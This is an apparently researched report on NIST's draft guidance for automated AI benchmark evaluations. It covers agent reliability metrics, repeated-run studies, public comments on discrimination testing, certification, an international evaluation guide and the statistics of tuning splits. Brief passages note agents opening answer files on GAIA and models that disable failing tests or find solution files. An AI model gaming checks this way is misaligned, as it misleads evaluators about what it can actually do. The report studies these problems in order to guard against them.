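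Both halves of that comparison have weaknesses. The test software disrupts 20% of tool calls, but in the paper's pseudocode it then retries each disrupted call up to three times, and only about one in ten still fails. The agent would therefore see a fault in about 2% of its calls, and could complete most 20-call tasks without seeing any. High scores for handling faults are not very impressive under those conditions. The rewordings may be unfair in the other direction, because a language model wrote them and could have dropped a detail. In one of the paper's own examples, "3 checked bags" becomes three bags "with me", which an airline agent could reasonably take to mean hand luggage. (That example comes from a different style of rewording than the one used for the main results.)

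The study also compared all 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks with the 26 sound ones. Leaving out the wrongly graded tasks raised predictability for nearly every agent, because grading errors can make an agent look overconfident. For example, if an agent is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, but the answer key wrongly fails a fifth of its correct answers, its recorded success rate is 72%. In its comment, Princeton University suggests that such errors can distort reliability more than accuracy. The paper offers weaker support for this, because accuracy also rose significantly on the sound tasks, while consistency and robustness showed no clear improvement.

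GAIA also had faults, which the researchers fixed before the final version. Agents could open a file containing the answers, recognize the benchmark from a file path, or look up the answers on public websites. A missing software component also made agents fail every task with a spreadsheet.

### Does reliability really lag behind?

The scores on the tracker complicate the main conclusion, because the four most reliable of the 15 agents are also the four most accurate. This is partly a result of how the metrics work. An agent that always reports 95% confidence gets a calibration score of 0.55 if it is right half the time and 0.85 if it is right 80% of the time, even though its stated confidence is no better at distinguishing its successes from its failures. Outcome consistency also rises automatically as success rates approach 100%. It is high for very weak agents as well. The least accurate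 of the 15, at 17%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency because it fails so regularly.

Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 17% to 80%, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. A third of the reliability score is robustness, which was already high for most of the older models and had little room to grow. So we would expect a flatter line for reliability even if agents were becoming more dependable at a good pace. The findings on individual metrics, such as discrimination on GAIA, are more informative than the overall trend.

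Other researchers have since repeated tasks with newer models, and their results vary widely by benchmark. The most favorable come from *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which gave 19 models five attempts at each of 467 tasks involving long chains of software requests. The leading models were also the most consistent, scoring 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points lower when all five attempts had to succeed than they did on average. Two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, lost 15 and 26 points.

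*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) set a harder standard, with 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 did best, solving 47.5% of the tasks every time. Kimi-K3 solved 94% at least once but only 18% every time, much like assistant B. (An agent with a 98% chance of success on every attempt would still fail at least once in 20 attempts on a third of its tasks, so these figures aren't comparable with results from five attempts.)

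In the same data, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, averaged 46% and solved 12% of the tasks every time. The company's later GPT-6 Astra averaged 58% and solved 47% every time. The average rose by 12 points while the share of tasks solved every time rose by 35, the opposite of what the Princeton study would lead us to expect. This is one pair of models on one benchmark, but it suggests that the gap between accuracy and consistency can narrow quickly.

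Coding agents are less consistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), scores fell by half to two-thirds when agents had to succeed in all three attempts instead of just one. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that one of Anthropic's Sonnet models solved 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 of them every time.

Consistency can also change which model a buyer should choose. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests programming in unfamiliar code, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. A programmer who can check several versions would do better with Opus 5.5, while one who needs the first attempt to be right might prefer Astra. A steady benchmark score is not evidence that an agent is reliable. A third model, Claude Fable 5.1, had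 the most stable overall score from run to run but the least stable results on individual tasks, because gains on some tasks canceled out losses on others.

Repeated attempts can also expose persistent weaknesses. On one category of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, 11 of 13 agents did not solve a single task in all three attempts.

Agents are still poor at recognizing their own mistakes. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a later study involving some of the Princeton researchers, tested five OpenAI-based agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers. The agents succeeded 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 32%. None could tell its successes from its failures better than chance, although this is hard to measure precisely with so few failures. The more accurate agents in this small sample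 were also more consistent.

### Assisting people and acting alone

How reliable an agent needs to be depends on what happens to its output. If the rail agency's assistant only drafts replies, a clerk can correct a wrong refund before it is paid, but if the assistant pays refunds itself, each mistake reaches a passenger. Princeton University calls the first use augmentation and the second automation, and wants reports to specify which one their conclusions apply to. Consistency may even be undesirable for some kinds of assistance, such as brainstorming, where a tool that always produces the same ideas is not much use.

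Human review helps only if the reviewer notices the errors. A clerk who has approved 200 correct drafts in a row may read the next one less carefully. The agency should therefore test the clerk and the assistant together before it accepts a lower standard for the assistant.

Rabanser and colleagues think agents doing high-stakes work without human review need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of their failures stops mattering. They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach that level. They expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so they reject a straight-line projection of their own data, which would give perfect reliability within about three years.

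Five runs per task can't show that an agent meets such a standard. An agent with a 55% chance of success on a task will pass it five times in a row about 5% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, an evaluator would need about 3,000 independent runs without a failure. Repeated benchmark runs are a good way to identify agents that are clearly too inconsistent to act alone. Approving an agent to act alone would also require a limited trial with real requests, and monitoring afterward.

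Others have begun to turn the framework into rules for particular settings. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends repeated runs, most of the same measures, and minimum results that an organization sets before testing. It keeps the measures separate so that a high score on one can't make up for a failure on another. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions for agents that change outside systems or retain memory: whether they can recover from errors and whether people can control them.

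### What Princeton wants changed

Princeton University proposes changes to most of the nine practices. Many of them extend text that is already in the draft:

| Practice | What the draft already has | What Princeton wants added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Objectives | A focus on capability; worst-case behavior as an emerging practice | The four dimensions as standard objectives, especially for agents |
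| 1.2 Benchmark selection | Guidance on matching a benchmark to the objective | A check that the benchmark allows repeated runs, varied conditions, confidence ratings and explicit rules |
| 2.1 Protocol | Four design principles; number of trials as a setting; sensitivity analyses | Reliability as a fifth principle, with repeated runs as a requirement |
| 2.3 Tracking results | Tracking of results over time | Tracking of reliability as well as accuracy |
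| 2.4 Debugging | A discussion of common bugs | A warning that wrong answer keys distort reliability scores |
| 3.1 Statistics | Two sources of chance variation; a caution about prompts and test conditions | Variation on each task, worst outcomes and the spread of failure severity |
| 3.2 Sharing | Item-level results and transcripts | Results for each run, scores for each dimension, and the effect of changed conditions |
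| 3.3 Claims | Advice to qualify conclusions | Warnings that one run doesn't establish reliability, and that higher accuracy doesn't imply it |

The comment's strongest request is that the draft mention a second reason for repeating trials. The draft treats the number of trials per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, which is sensible for an average score, since repeating items often adds little precision. But an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent is more like A or B has to repeat the tasks, because one attempt per task can't distinguish them, however many tasks are added. NIST should include this second reason even if it accepts nothing else in the comment.

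The case for measuring a complete reliability profile in every evaluation is weaker, partly because it takes so many runs. More than 500 runs for 14 models and two benchmarks is about 18 passes through each benchmark per model. If one pass through τ-bench's airline tasks takes 1,000 model calls, a full profile takes about 18,000, not counting calls for the simulated customers and the judge. That is reasonable for testing an agent that will issue thousands of refunds, but excessive for a buyer narrowing five vendors to two.

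Evaluators who only want to know how many tasks an agent solves in all five runs can stop repeating a task after its first failure. For assistant B, this would cut the average from five runs per task to fewer than three, but evaluators would then lack the data for the outcome consistency formula. They could also reduce testing by using the rewordings and faults only on the finalists.

The evidence is also too narrow to justify fixed metrics in national guidance. Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks, one of them with 26 tasks, and a single scaffold for each. They acknowledge that another scaffold could give quite different results and that their choice of metrics is partly subjective. Their consistency formula changed within months of the comment. None of the twelve metrics measures failures over a period of time, although NIST's own framework includes a time period in its definition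 of reliability. The researchers respond that nobody has yet defined an AI agent's normal operating conditions well enough to calculate a failure rate over time, so the field should start with what it can measure.

NIST could adopt the four dimensions as questions for evaluators to consider under Practice 1.1, and put the formulas in examples or an appendix. For agents that will act without human review, it could recommend that evaluators repeat runs and report the worst failures. Several of the other requests require almost no extra work. For example, an evaluator who has already run each task five times only needs to publish the five results instead of their average.

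## What civil rights groups and other commenters found missing

The only public comments on the draft are those that commenters posted themselves. They include Princeton University's comment on agent reliability, a letter from 18 civil society organizations, and a shorter comment from The Box Commons. AI developers, trade associations and standards bodies appear to have posted none. Developers run benchmark evaluations routinely, so without their comments it's hard to tell whether companies consider the nine practices affordable.

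Their responses to other NIST documents suggest what they might think. When NIST proposed an outline for a broader standard on AI testing in 2025, TechNet (2025), an association of technology executives, welcomed an approach that helps practitioners design suitable tests instead of prescribing methods. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarizes responses to a separate request about agent security, in which nine industry and policy groups wanted guidance to be voluntary. One of them, an association of app developers, warned NIST not to assume that everyone has the computing resources of the largest companies. These groups would probably welcome the voluntary status of AI 800-2 and resist mandatory tests, but none of these filings discusses the draft's practices.

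### Support for the draft

All three public comments request additions to the draft, and none requests that anything be withdrawn. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), 18 organizations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, Common Cause and the National Consumer Law Center, "strongly support" the effort to make evaluations consistent. They argue that evaluation standards influence which AI systems companies build. They also think NIST has the expertise and credibility to bring order to the field while the United States has no comprehensive federal framework for AI.

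The Box Commons calls the draft "strong and timely" and the nine practices well structured. It particularly values the advice on agents, because many organizations already use agents without a settled way to test them. It also approves of CAISI's openness about the limits of automated benchmarks.

The alliance, which supports the draft, tried it on a real problem. It tested several language models that recommended homes to buyers, looking for racial bias and for steering, which means directing buyers toward or away from neighborhoods because of race. The alliance concluded that the most consequential decisions come under Practices 1.1 and 1.2, where the evaluator chooses what to measure. An evaluator who checked only whether each home fit the buyer's budget could follow the other seven practices perfectly and never detect steering.

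The letter does not name the models or give any scores, so readers can't judge how biased the recommendations were. Staff checked the raw data by hand and found invented facts and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The alliance also worried that a provider might retire the LLM judge, which would break the evaluation, so it wants evaluators to plan for a replacement. Before switching, an evaluator could have both judges score the same saved answers to see how much of any later change in scores comes from the new judge.

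### Testing for discrimination

The coalition mainly wants the framework to make civil rights principles explicit requirements. Under Practice 1.1, it wants evaluators to test for disparate treatment and disparate impact in seven high-stakes fields: housing, lending, criminal justice, employment, healthcare, child welfare and education. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or disability. Disparate impact means that a system's rules appear neutral but put one group at a disadvantage.

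The coalition argues that government agencies are already using AI in several of these fields, often without adequate evaluation. Developers also tend to optimize their models for whatever evaluators measure, so leaving discrimination out of the tests could affect the models themselves. Two of the press reports the coalition cites, on the use of ChatGPT at a federal humanities agency and on a flawed AI tool for reviewing veterans' contracts, are better evidence of hasty adoption than of discrimination.

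Automated benchmarks are well suited to finding disparate treatment. An evaluator could write 300 requests from home buyers for neighborhood recommendations and submit each one twice, changing only a detail that indicates the buyer's race. The recommendations will sometimes differ by chance, so the evaluator should also submit each request twice unchanged. If the recommended neighborhoods differ about equally often in both cases, and the differences don't follow a pattern, race probably has little effect on the answers.

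Disparate impact is easier to miss, because a system can be equally accurate for two groups and still make different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a housing authority uses a model to decide who qualifies for help with rent. It tests the model on 200 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group qualifies:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
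| Qualified applicants wrongly rejected | 5 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
| Unqualified applicants wrongly approved | 15 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
| Applicants approved | 110 of 200 (55%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

A qualified applicant from group B is three times as likely to be turned away. Publishing the model's accuracy for each group would be one way to meet the coalition's request for "disaggregated" results, but it would not reveal this difference. To show it, the housing authority has to report both kinds of error separately.

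Comparing error rates between groups also requires a large test. The 95% interval for the 10-point difference in wrongful rejections runs from about 2 to 18 points. To reliably distinguish a 5% rate from an 8% rate, the authority would need over 1,000 qualified applicants in each group. The coalition wants separate results for at least seven characteristics, so evaluators would have to collect many more test items or accept wide margins of error for small groups.

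CAISI would also have to decide how specific to be about fairness. If more people qualify in one group than in the other, an imperfect system can't have equal rates of false approvals and false denials across the groups and also make approvals equally likely to be correct in each. An evaluator has to choose which difference matters most, partly based on the law. This is a good argument for another of the coalition's requests, that technical staff design evaluations together with legal and compliance teams.

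Under Practice 1.2, the coalition wants evaluators to document whether a benchmark can detect and remedy disparities in a particular field. Documenting whether it can detect them is sensible, but any remedy has to come from the developer or the organization using the system.

### Benchmarks for housing, lending and other fields

The coalition also wants NIST and CAISI to put resources into public benchmarks for the same seven fields. It says existing benchmarks largely fail to measure steering, geographic bias and proxy discrimination, in which something like a postal code stands in for race. Housing is its leading example because a person's address affects access to schools, jobs and healthcare. A benchmark might test whether a model reproduces redlining, the historical practice of denying loans or services to whole neighborhoods because of their residents' race.

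In the same part of the letter, the coalition asks CAISI to address contamination in civil rights tests. It warns that a model may score well because the benchmark leaves out many forms of discrimination. That is a problem of construct validity, and it can occur even if the model has never seen the questions. Writing a wider range of questions would help, but keeping them secret would not. Contamination is a separate risk, because a developer could train a model to handle a published set of fairness questions without making it fairer elsewhere.

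CAISI supports benchmarks for particular fields, but so far for different purposes. DualChem, for example, which FedScoop covered, deals with chemistry risks. NIST's AITE program, which tests models on hidden data, could eventually be more useful to the coalition. Once NIST adds language tasks, the alliance could offer a housing dataset, but other housing groups couldn't inspect the questions because they would be hidden.

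NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) lists the agency's tasks under the AI Action Plan, including revising its AI Risk Management Framework to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion. Testing whether a lender's system complies with antidiscrimination law is a different matter, but CAISI may still be reluctant, for political reasons, to add civil rights language to a new document. The plan also calls for work in particular domains to develop standards and measure productivity.

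### Certification, retesting and readers without technical training

The Box Commons, which promotes safety credentials for AI agents and so has a stake in the subject, focuses on what happens to evaluation results after publication. It says that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluations, and that the insurers Armilla AI and Relm Insurance already use such data to price liability coverage for companies operating AI.

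A certifier needs more rules than a developer testing its own model. The Box Commons lists independent evaluators, fixed pass marks, results that others can reproduce even when someone is trying to manipulate the test, and a record of who handled the data. A rail assistant with a true accuracy of 88% would have about a 23% chance of passing a certification test that requires 90% on 200 requests. If the vendor could try three times with new requests, the chance would rise to about 54%. A certifier therefore has to limit retakes or count every attempt, which matters much less to a developer who only wants to know whether the assistant is improving.

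The Box Commons also wants advice on how often to repeat an evaluation and which changes should prompt a new one. A certificate from January may mean little in July if the vendor has updated the model or its scaffold. Running the full test after every small change would be expensive, but a vendor could rerun a fixed subset after small changes and the full test after a major update.

The Box Commons' request about readers without technical training applies to Practice 3.3. An insurance underwriter may not understand a confidence interval, so the group suggests summaries that express results as risks. A summary for the housing authority's model might read, "About 5 in 100 qualified applicants from group A and 15 in 100 from group B were wrongly rejected in this test." The statistical appendix could give the margins of error.

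The Box Commons asks CAISI to treat behavioral safety as an objective separate from capability and security. An agent might complete its tasks and resist attacks but still fail to tell customers that it isn't human. An evaluator can test some of this behavior automatically, but a person may have to judge whether an agent handled a distressed user well.

### What fits in a voluntary guide

Several of the coalition's requests use words like "require" and "mandatory", which don't fit a voluntary guide. CAISI can't use AI 800-2 to compel a landlord to monitor a system. If the guide clearly recommended a test, that would still help a housing authority that wanted to put the test in a contract, and legislators and regulators could refer to the recommendation.

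Most of the requests about Practices 1.1, 1.2 and 3.3 would fit in the draft if CAISI rewrote them as recommendations. The draft focuses on capabilities, but a paired test for steering uses ordinary benchmark methods, and CAISI could add it as an example in a paragraph. The proposed system of tiers, with stricter standards for high-stakes fields, would be a much larger change. It would cover human oversight and monitoring after deployment as well as benchmarks, and CAISI would have to decide which uses belong in which tier. Small developers would also have to pay for the extra tests.

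Human review, field tests and monitoring are mostly outside the scope of a guide to automated benchmarks. NIST expected to cover other types of evaluation separately, so readers can reasonably look for these subjects in other documents.

### Monitoring after deployment

CAISI published NIST AI 800-4 in March 2026, while the comment period was still open. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on 87 papers and three workshops, which included about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. They sort monitoring into six categories:

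- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether the service remains consistent across its infrastructure;
- human factors, such as whether people find the system transparent;
- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with regulations and directives;
- large-scale effects on people.

A housing authority could check for discrimination as part of compliance, and could compare rejection rates between groups every month. A difference in those rates would only be a reason to investigate, because real applications have no known correct decisions to check the system against. Staff would still have to review a sample of decisions to estimate how many qualified people the system had rejected.

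Rao and colleagues argue that testing before release isn't enough, partly because laboratory tests can't reproduce all the ways people will use a system. This supports what both the coalition and The Box Commons want. But AI 800-4's main contribution is a list of gaps, barriers and open questions, including how often to monitor, which is close to what The Box Commons asked. The report also records practitioners' repeated calls for guidance on field studies and on monitoring incidents.

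NIST's editorial board approved the report on 13 February, more than six weeks before the coalition sent its letter, so the points the two documents share were not a response to the letter. However, an outside reviewer from the Center for Democracy and Technology, which signed the letter, had commented on drafts of the report.

### Tests built around an organization's own aims

The draft of NIST AI 200-2, released on 7 August 2026, comes closer to offering a method. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) describes an assessment as a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on "blocks" related to the concepts the organization wants to measure. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

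The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists. A housing authority might use them like this:

1. *Articulate and organize.* The authority decides that it wants equally qualified applicants to get equal treatment.
2. *Define and construct.* It designs a benchmark with paired applications and a trial in which caseworkers use the model.
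3. *Apply and measure.* It runs both and records errors for each group.
4. *Synthesize and interrogate.* It decides whether the evidence justifies using the model, and what it still doesn't know.

According to Marks, a compliance adviser, NIST recommends combining complementary methods and recognizes the importance of real-world testing. This would meet much of the coalition's request for several methods of evaluation. NIST also warns about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. The coalition is similarly concerned about developers optimizing for benchmarks.

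The framework's flexibility also limits how much it can help the coalition. An organization can follow all four stages without testing for discrimination if fair treatment isn't one of its aims. Marks values the flexibility because a standard list of tests can turn into a checklist people complete without learning much. He would rather ask what the evaluators wanted to learn, why they chose their measurements, which assumptions affected the results and what they didn't test. Those questions would help the nontechnical readers The Box Commons has in mind. But the framework doesn't solve the problem of certification, because certificates are comparable only if certifiers use the same tests and pass marks.

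### Studies of how much AI helps people

NIST's November draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, is the most recent of the three documents. An uplift study typically compares people who use an AI system with people who don't. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) examines the methodological challenges of such studies, including randomized controlled trials, in which researchers assign participants to the two groups by chance.

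CAISI is interested in uplift in ordinary work as well as in misuse. NIST lists studies of AI-driven productivity among the center's measurement projects, along with field tests that collect users' preferences in real workflows. These studies can answer questions that an automated benchmark can't, such as whether caseworkers make better decisions with a model's advice.

Averages can hide differences between groups here too. Suppose an assistant raises the share of applicants who complete a housing form correctly from 70% to 90% among native English speakers, but only from 50% to 52% among others. If the groups are the same size, the average gain is 11 points, even though half the applicants benefit very little and the gap between the groups grows from 20 points to 38. The coalition has until 22 February 2027 to ask NIST to recommend reporting results by group in this document as well.

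### Requests that remain open

The table compares the main requests with the closest work at NIST as of early December 2026. One entry refers to draft templates that help developers document datasets and models for the public. CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* describes these templates.

| Request | Closest NIST work | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
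| Tests for discrimination | AI 200-2 lets an organization set this as an aim | A recommendation to do so in high-stakes fields |
| Benchmarks for housing and lending | AITE plans to cover many domains | An announced benchmark for either field |
| Monitoring after deployment | AI 800-4 describes the challenges | A set of recommended practices |
| Human review and field tests | AI 200-2 and SP 2400-801 | Final versions of both drafts |
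| Action after a test finds harm | The AI Risk Management Framework covers responses to risk in general | Advice tied to particular evaluation results |
| Rules for certification | AI 200-2 supports customized tests | Common pass marks, limits on retakes and rules on independence |
| A schedule for retesting | AI 800-4 lists the timing of monitoring as an open question | Advice on which updates should prompt a new test |
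| Results for non-technical readers | Draft documentation templates | A plain-language format for test results |

Some of these gaps would take years to fill, since a good lending benchmark needs realistic applications, correct decisions and enough people from each group. CAISI could deal with others in the final version of AI 800-2. It could advise evaluators to consider whether errors fall more heavily on some groups (Practice 1.1) and to state which updates would make a result out of date (Practice 3.3).

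## Who has built on the draft

The clearest use of AI 800-2 outside NIST is in the July 2026 *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network names the draft as the most notable earlier guidance it built on. CAISI's agreement on testing AI for federal agencies has a similar purpose, but the public announcements don't mention the draft. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets similar requirements for evaluators, but it predates the draft.

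### From San Diego to Seoul

CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, founded the Network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are government bodies from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. In December 2025, CAISI hosted members and companies in San Diego, alongside the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

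On 13 February 2026, two weeks after NIST released the draft, the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should:

- set clear objectives before they develop or run a test;
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work;
- decide whether to measure best-case performance or performance in expected use;
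- check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short;
- describe each evaluation separately in a report;
- make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
- strengthen validity, partly by reporting uncertainty;
- consider how a system performs in different languages and cultures.

Five of these closely match parts of the draft: objectives, transparency, best-case or typical performance, quality checks and validity. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents the consensus as reflecting CAISI's own work, including the draft. UK AISI's account of the same list doesn't mention the draft. CAISI was presumably still writing the draft when it hosted the meeting, so the draft and the consensus could have influenced each other.

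The United Kingdom, as the Network's coordinator for 2026, took on the job of turning the list into detailed guidance. Members met again in Seoul in July, and the Network completed the guide at about the same time. In UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the institute credits AI 800-2 directly. It also links three of February's open questions to posts by individual members:

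| Open question | Member's answer |
|---|---|
| What should evaluators prioritize? | France: work out which decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then start with light testing |
| What should they share? | Canada: be as open as possible, but withhold sensitive material such as weapons-related datasets and details of jailbreaks |
| How should they test whole systems, not just models? | Singapore: identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment, and measure how the system reached its results as well as the results |
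| Should they start from a theory of how harm could occur? | No post listed |
| How flexible should report templates be? | No post listed |

The Canadian post, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, also mentions a contribution from the EU AI Office's safety unit. The French advice could save the rail agency some money, because the agency has no reason to run the benchmark if it will buy the cheapest assistant whatever the scores.

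### The two texts compared

The Network's guide follows the draft's order of steps as far as debugging, and then stops.

| | NIST draft | Network guide |
|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Technical staff at developers, deployers and third-party evaluators | Third-party evaluators, including new ones |
| Objectives and benchmarks (1.1, 1.2) | Two practices | The same two steps, in less detail |
| Design principles (2.1) | Four | Three, with elicitation in a section of its own |
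| Code, runs and debugging (2.2 to 2.4) | Three practices | The same three steps, in less detail |
| Statistical analysis (3.1) | One practice | One sentence in the debugging section, plus brief advice on the number of items and trials |
| Sharing and claims (3.2, 3.3) | Two practices | No section on either; interpretation of results is out of scope |
| Agents | Included | Out of scope |

The main text of the guide names AI 800-2 ten times. Seven of those mentions refer readers to the draft for more detail, on subjects from choosing a benchmark to writing code, so a new evaluator needs both documents. If CAISI publishes a different final version, the guide's links will lead to outdated advice until someone updates them.

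Readers who use both should watch the vocabulary, because the Network mostly says "evaluation" where the draft says "benchmark".

The Network's guide leaves out agents because they raise further problems, such as how to design a scaffold and isolate the test environment. For agents, it refers readers to the draft, METR, Rabanser and colleagues, and Zhu and colleagues. The guide still warns about models that disable failing tests or find solution files, though this mostly happens with agents. UK AISI says agents will get particular attention in the Network's next guidance. Until then, the guide isn't enough for the rail agency, because its assistant changes bookings and pays refunds.

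Leaving out interpretation is probably a bigger loss. An evaluator could follow every step of the guide and still not know whether a score supports a claim about new passengers' requests or only about the requests in the test. In February, the Network had agreed on several principles for reporting. Two of them, on non-specialist readers and on languages and cultures, have no counterpart in the July guidance. The first is close to what The Box Commons asked CAISI to add to the draft.

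The Network's support for the draft is also less independent than its list of ten members suggests, because CAISI is one of them and contributed to the discussions. Still, the other members were willing to refer evaluators to an unfinished American document for details. The draft's ideas may also reach people who have not heard of it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) summarizes the guide for Australian readers without mentioning NIST.

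### The three-way data split

The Network says it aims to be more specific than existing guidance on elicitation. Its most concrete advice is to divide the test items into three sets that don't overlap. It refers readers to UK AISI's elicitation protocol for this, so the split is better evidence of AISI's influence than of NIST's. AISI considers it a core standard of machine learning to avoid "data leakage", in which information from the final test reaches the people or software doing the tuning.

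Suppose the rail agency has 200 passenger requests. It could divide them like this:

- **Exploratory set (2 to 5 items): 5 requests.** Staff read the assistant's replies by hand and look for obvious problems, such as dates in the wrong format.
- **Tuning set (typically 70–80%): 145 requests.** Staff try different prompts, tools and levels of reasoning effort, and keep the combination that scores best.
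- **Evaluation set (typically 20–30%): 50 requests.** Staff run the chosen combination and report this score.

The agency should assign requests to the two sets at random but keep related ones together. If 30 requests came from passengers on one canceled train and were split between the sets, tuning on those in the first set would help with those in the second.

#### Why tuning on the reported items inflates the score

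Suppose the agency skips the split and tries ten prompts on all 200 requests, and every prompt has a true success rate of 60%. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so some prompts will score above 60% and others below it. The agency then reports the highest score.

If the ten scores varied independently, the highest would average about 65%. But all ten prompts are tested on the same requests, so their scores share some of the luck. If half the variance is shared, the highest score averages about 64%. The assistant is no better than before, and the winning prompt's expected score on new requests is 60%.

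Trying more prompts makes this worse. The Network mentions that evaluators can use a language model to optimize prompts, which makes it easy to try a hundred. With 100 equally good prompts and the same shared variance, the best score would average about 66%.

Tuning can also fit the prompt to particular items. If staff read a failed conversation about taking a bicycle on a night train and add a sentence about bicycles to the prompt, the assistant may pass that item without improving on others.

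A separate evaluation set avoids both problems, because the agency didn't choose the prompt based on its results on those 50 requests. This works only if the agency doesn't use them until it has finished tuning. If it sees a disappointing 54%, goes back to tuning and tests on them again, it is using the evaluation set for tuning too.

#### What a small evaluation set costs

The price is a much wider margin of error. These figures use the simple formula for a score of 60%:

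| How the agency uses its 200 requests | Requests behind the reported score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Tunes and reports on all of them | 200 | ±6.8 points, around a score that is too high |
| Reports on 30% | 60 | ±12.4 points |
| Reports on 25% | 50 | ±13.6 points |
| Reports on 20% | 40 | ±15.2 points |
| Tunes on 50 and reports on 145 | 145 | ±8.0 points |

With 50 requests, a score of 60% is compatible with a true rate from 46% to 74%. The agency could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points between assistants A and B with 198 requests, but with 50 the difference would have to be at least about 12 points.

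In the ten-prompt example, the clean score from 50 requests typically misses the true rate by about 7 points, while the inflated score from all 200 misses it by about 5. So for a single assistant on a small benchmark, the split can make the estimate worse. The case for splitting is stronger when the agency compares vendors, because the vendors that tuned the most get the most inflated scores. A vendor that tried 100 prompts would gain about six points over one that tried a single prompt, and the usual confidence interval would not reveal this advantage.

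The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is usually what matters. With 10,000 items, an evaluator could tune on a few hundred and report results on the rest. The evaluation set also needs to be reasonably large in absolute terms, and 20–30% of a 200-item benchmark is too little for most purposes.

The rail agency would often do better to reverse the proportions, as in the last row of the table, although it would then choose its prompt less reliably. Suppose one of two prompts is 5 points better, and their results differ from request to request about as much as those of assistants A and B. The agency would pick the better prompt about 97% of the time with 145 tuning requests and about 87% with 50. That loss of reliability seems acceptable, since the margin would shrink from ±13.6 points to ±8.

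Cross-validation is another option if the agency has the resources for it. Staff divide the requests into five groups of 40, tune on four groups, score the fifth, and repeat until each group has been scored once. This uses all 200 requests for the final score and brings the margin back to roughly ±7 points. But each round may produce a different prompt, so the result describes the agency's tuning method rather than one finished assistant.

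The Network also asks evaluators to record each change they tried, the reason for it and its effect, so that readers can see how many attempts came before a score. The guide's glossary describes preregistration as best practice, which means agreeing on the experiments and drafting the report before starting to set up the model for testing. None of the guide's steps tells evaluators to do this, although it would discourage them from changing the plan after seeing the results.

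### The agreement on federal purchasing

On 18 March 2026, while the draft was still open for comment, NIST announced a memorandum of understanding between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA). The memorandum concerns USAi, a GSA platform where federal agencies can try out and adopt generative AI.

NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) and a GSA release describe the arrangement. CAISI will supply tools and advice on methods, and will help GSA select and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. GSA's obligations are vaguer. It will provide the platform and its contacts across the government. The two will jointly write guidelines and checklists for other agencies, and they plan to develop tools for measuring performance after deployment. Neither release gives a deadline or a budget.

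As of early December 2026, NIST's list of CAISI news includes the memorandum but no guideline, checklist or tool that came out of the agreement. CAISI may have helped GSA privately, which the list wouldn't show.

USAi has grown in the meantime. In June, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (Bordoloi, 2026) reported that more than 25 agencies were using it and that GSA planned to add 16 by the end of the year. In September, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA had started charging for the platform. GSA aims to handle acquisition and testing for the agencies that pay, according to *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (Bracken, 2026). This makes the promised guidelines more important, because an agency that relies on GSA's tests needs to know how GSA ran them.

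Neither announcement mentions AI 800-2. The closest link is in slides dated 27 March, where NIST (2026) groups its projects by the parts of America's AI Action Plan they carry out. The slides list AI 800-2 under the instruction to publish guidelines and resources for federal agencies' own evaluations. NIST cites the same instruction in its statement on the GSA agreement. The slides also list GSA as a CAISI partner, but on a different page and without connecting it to the draft.

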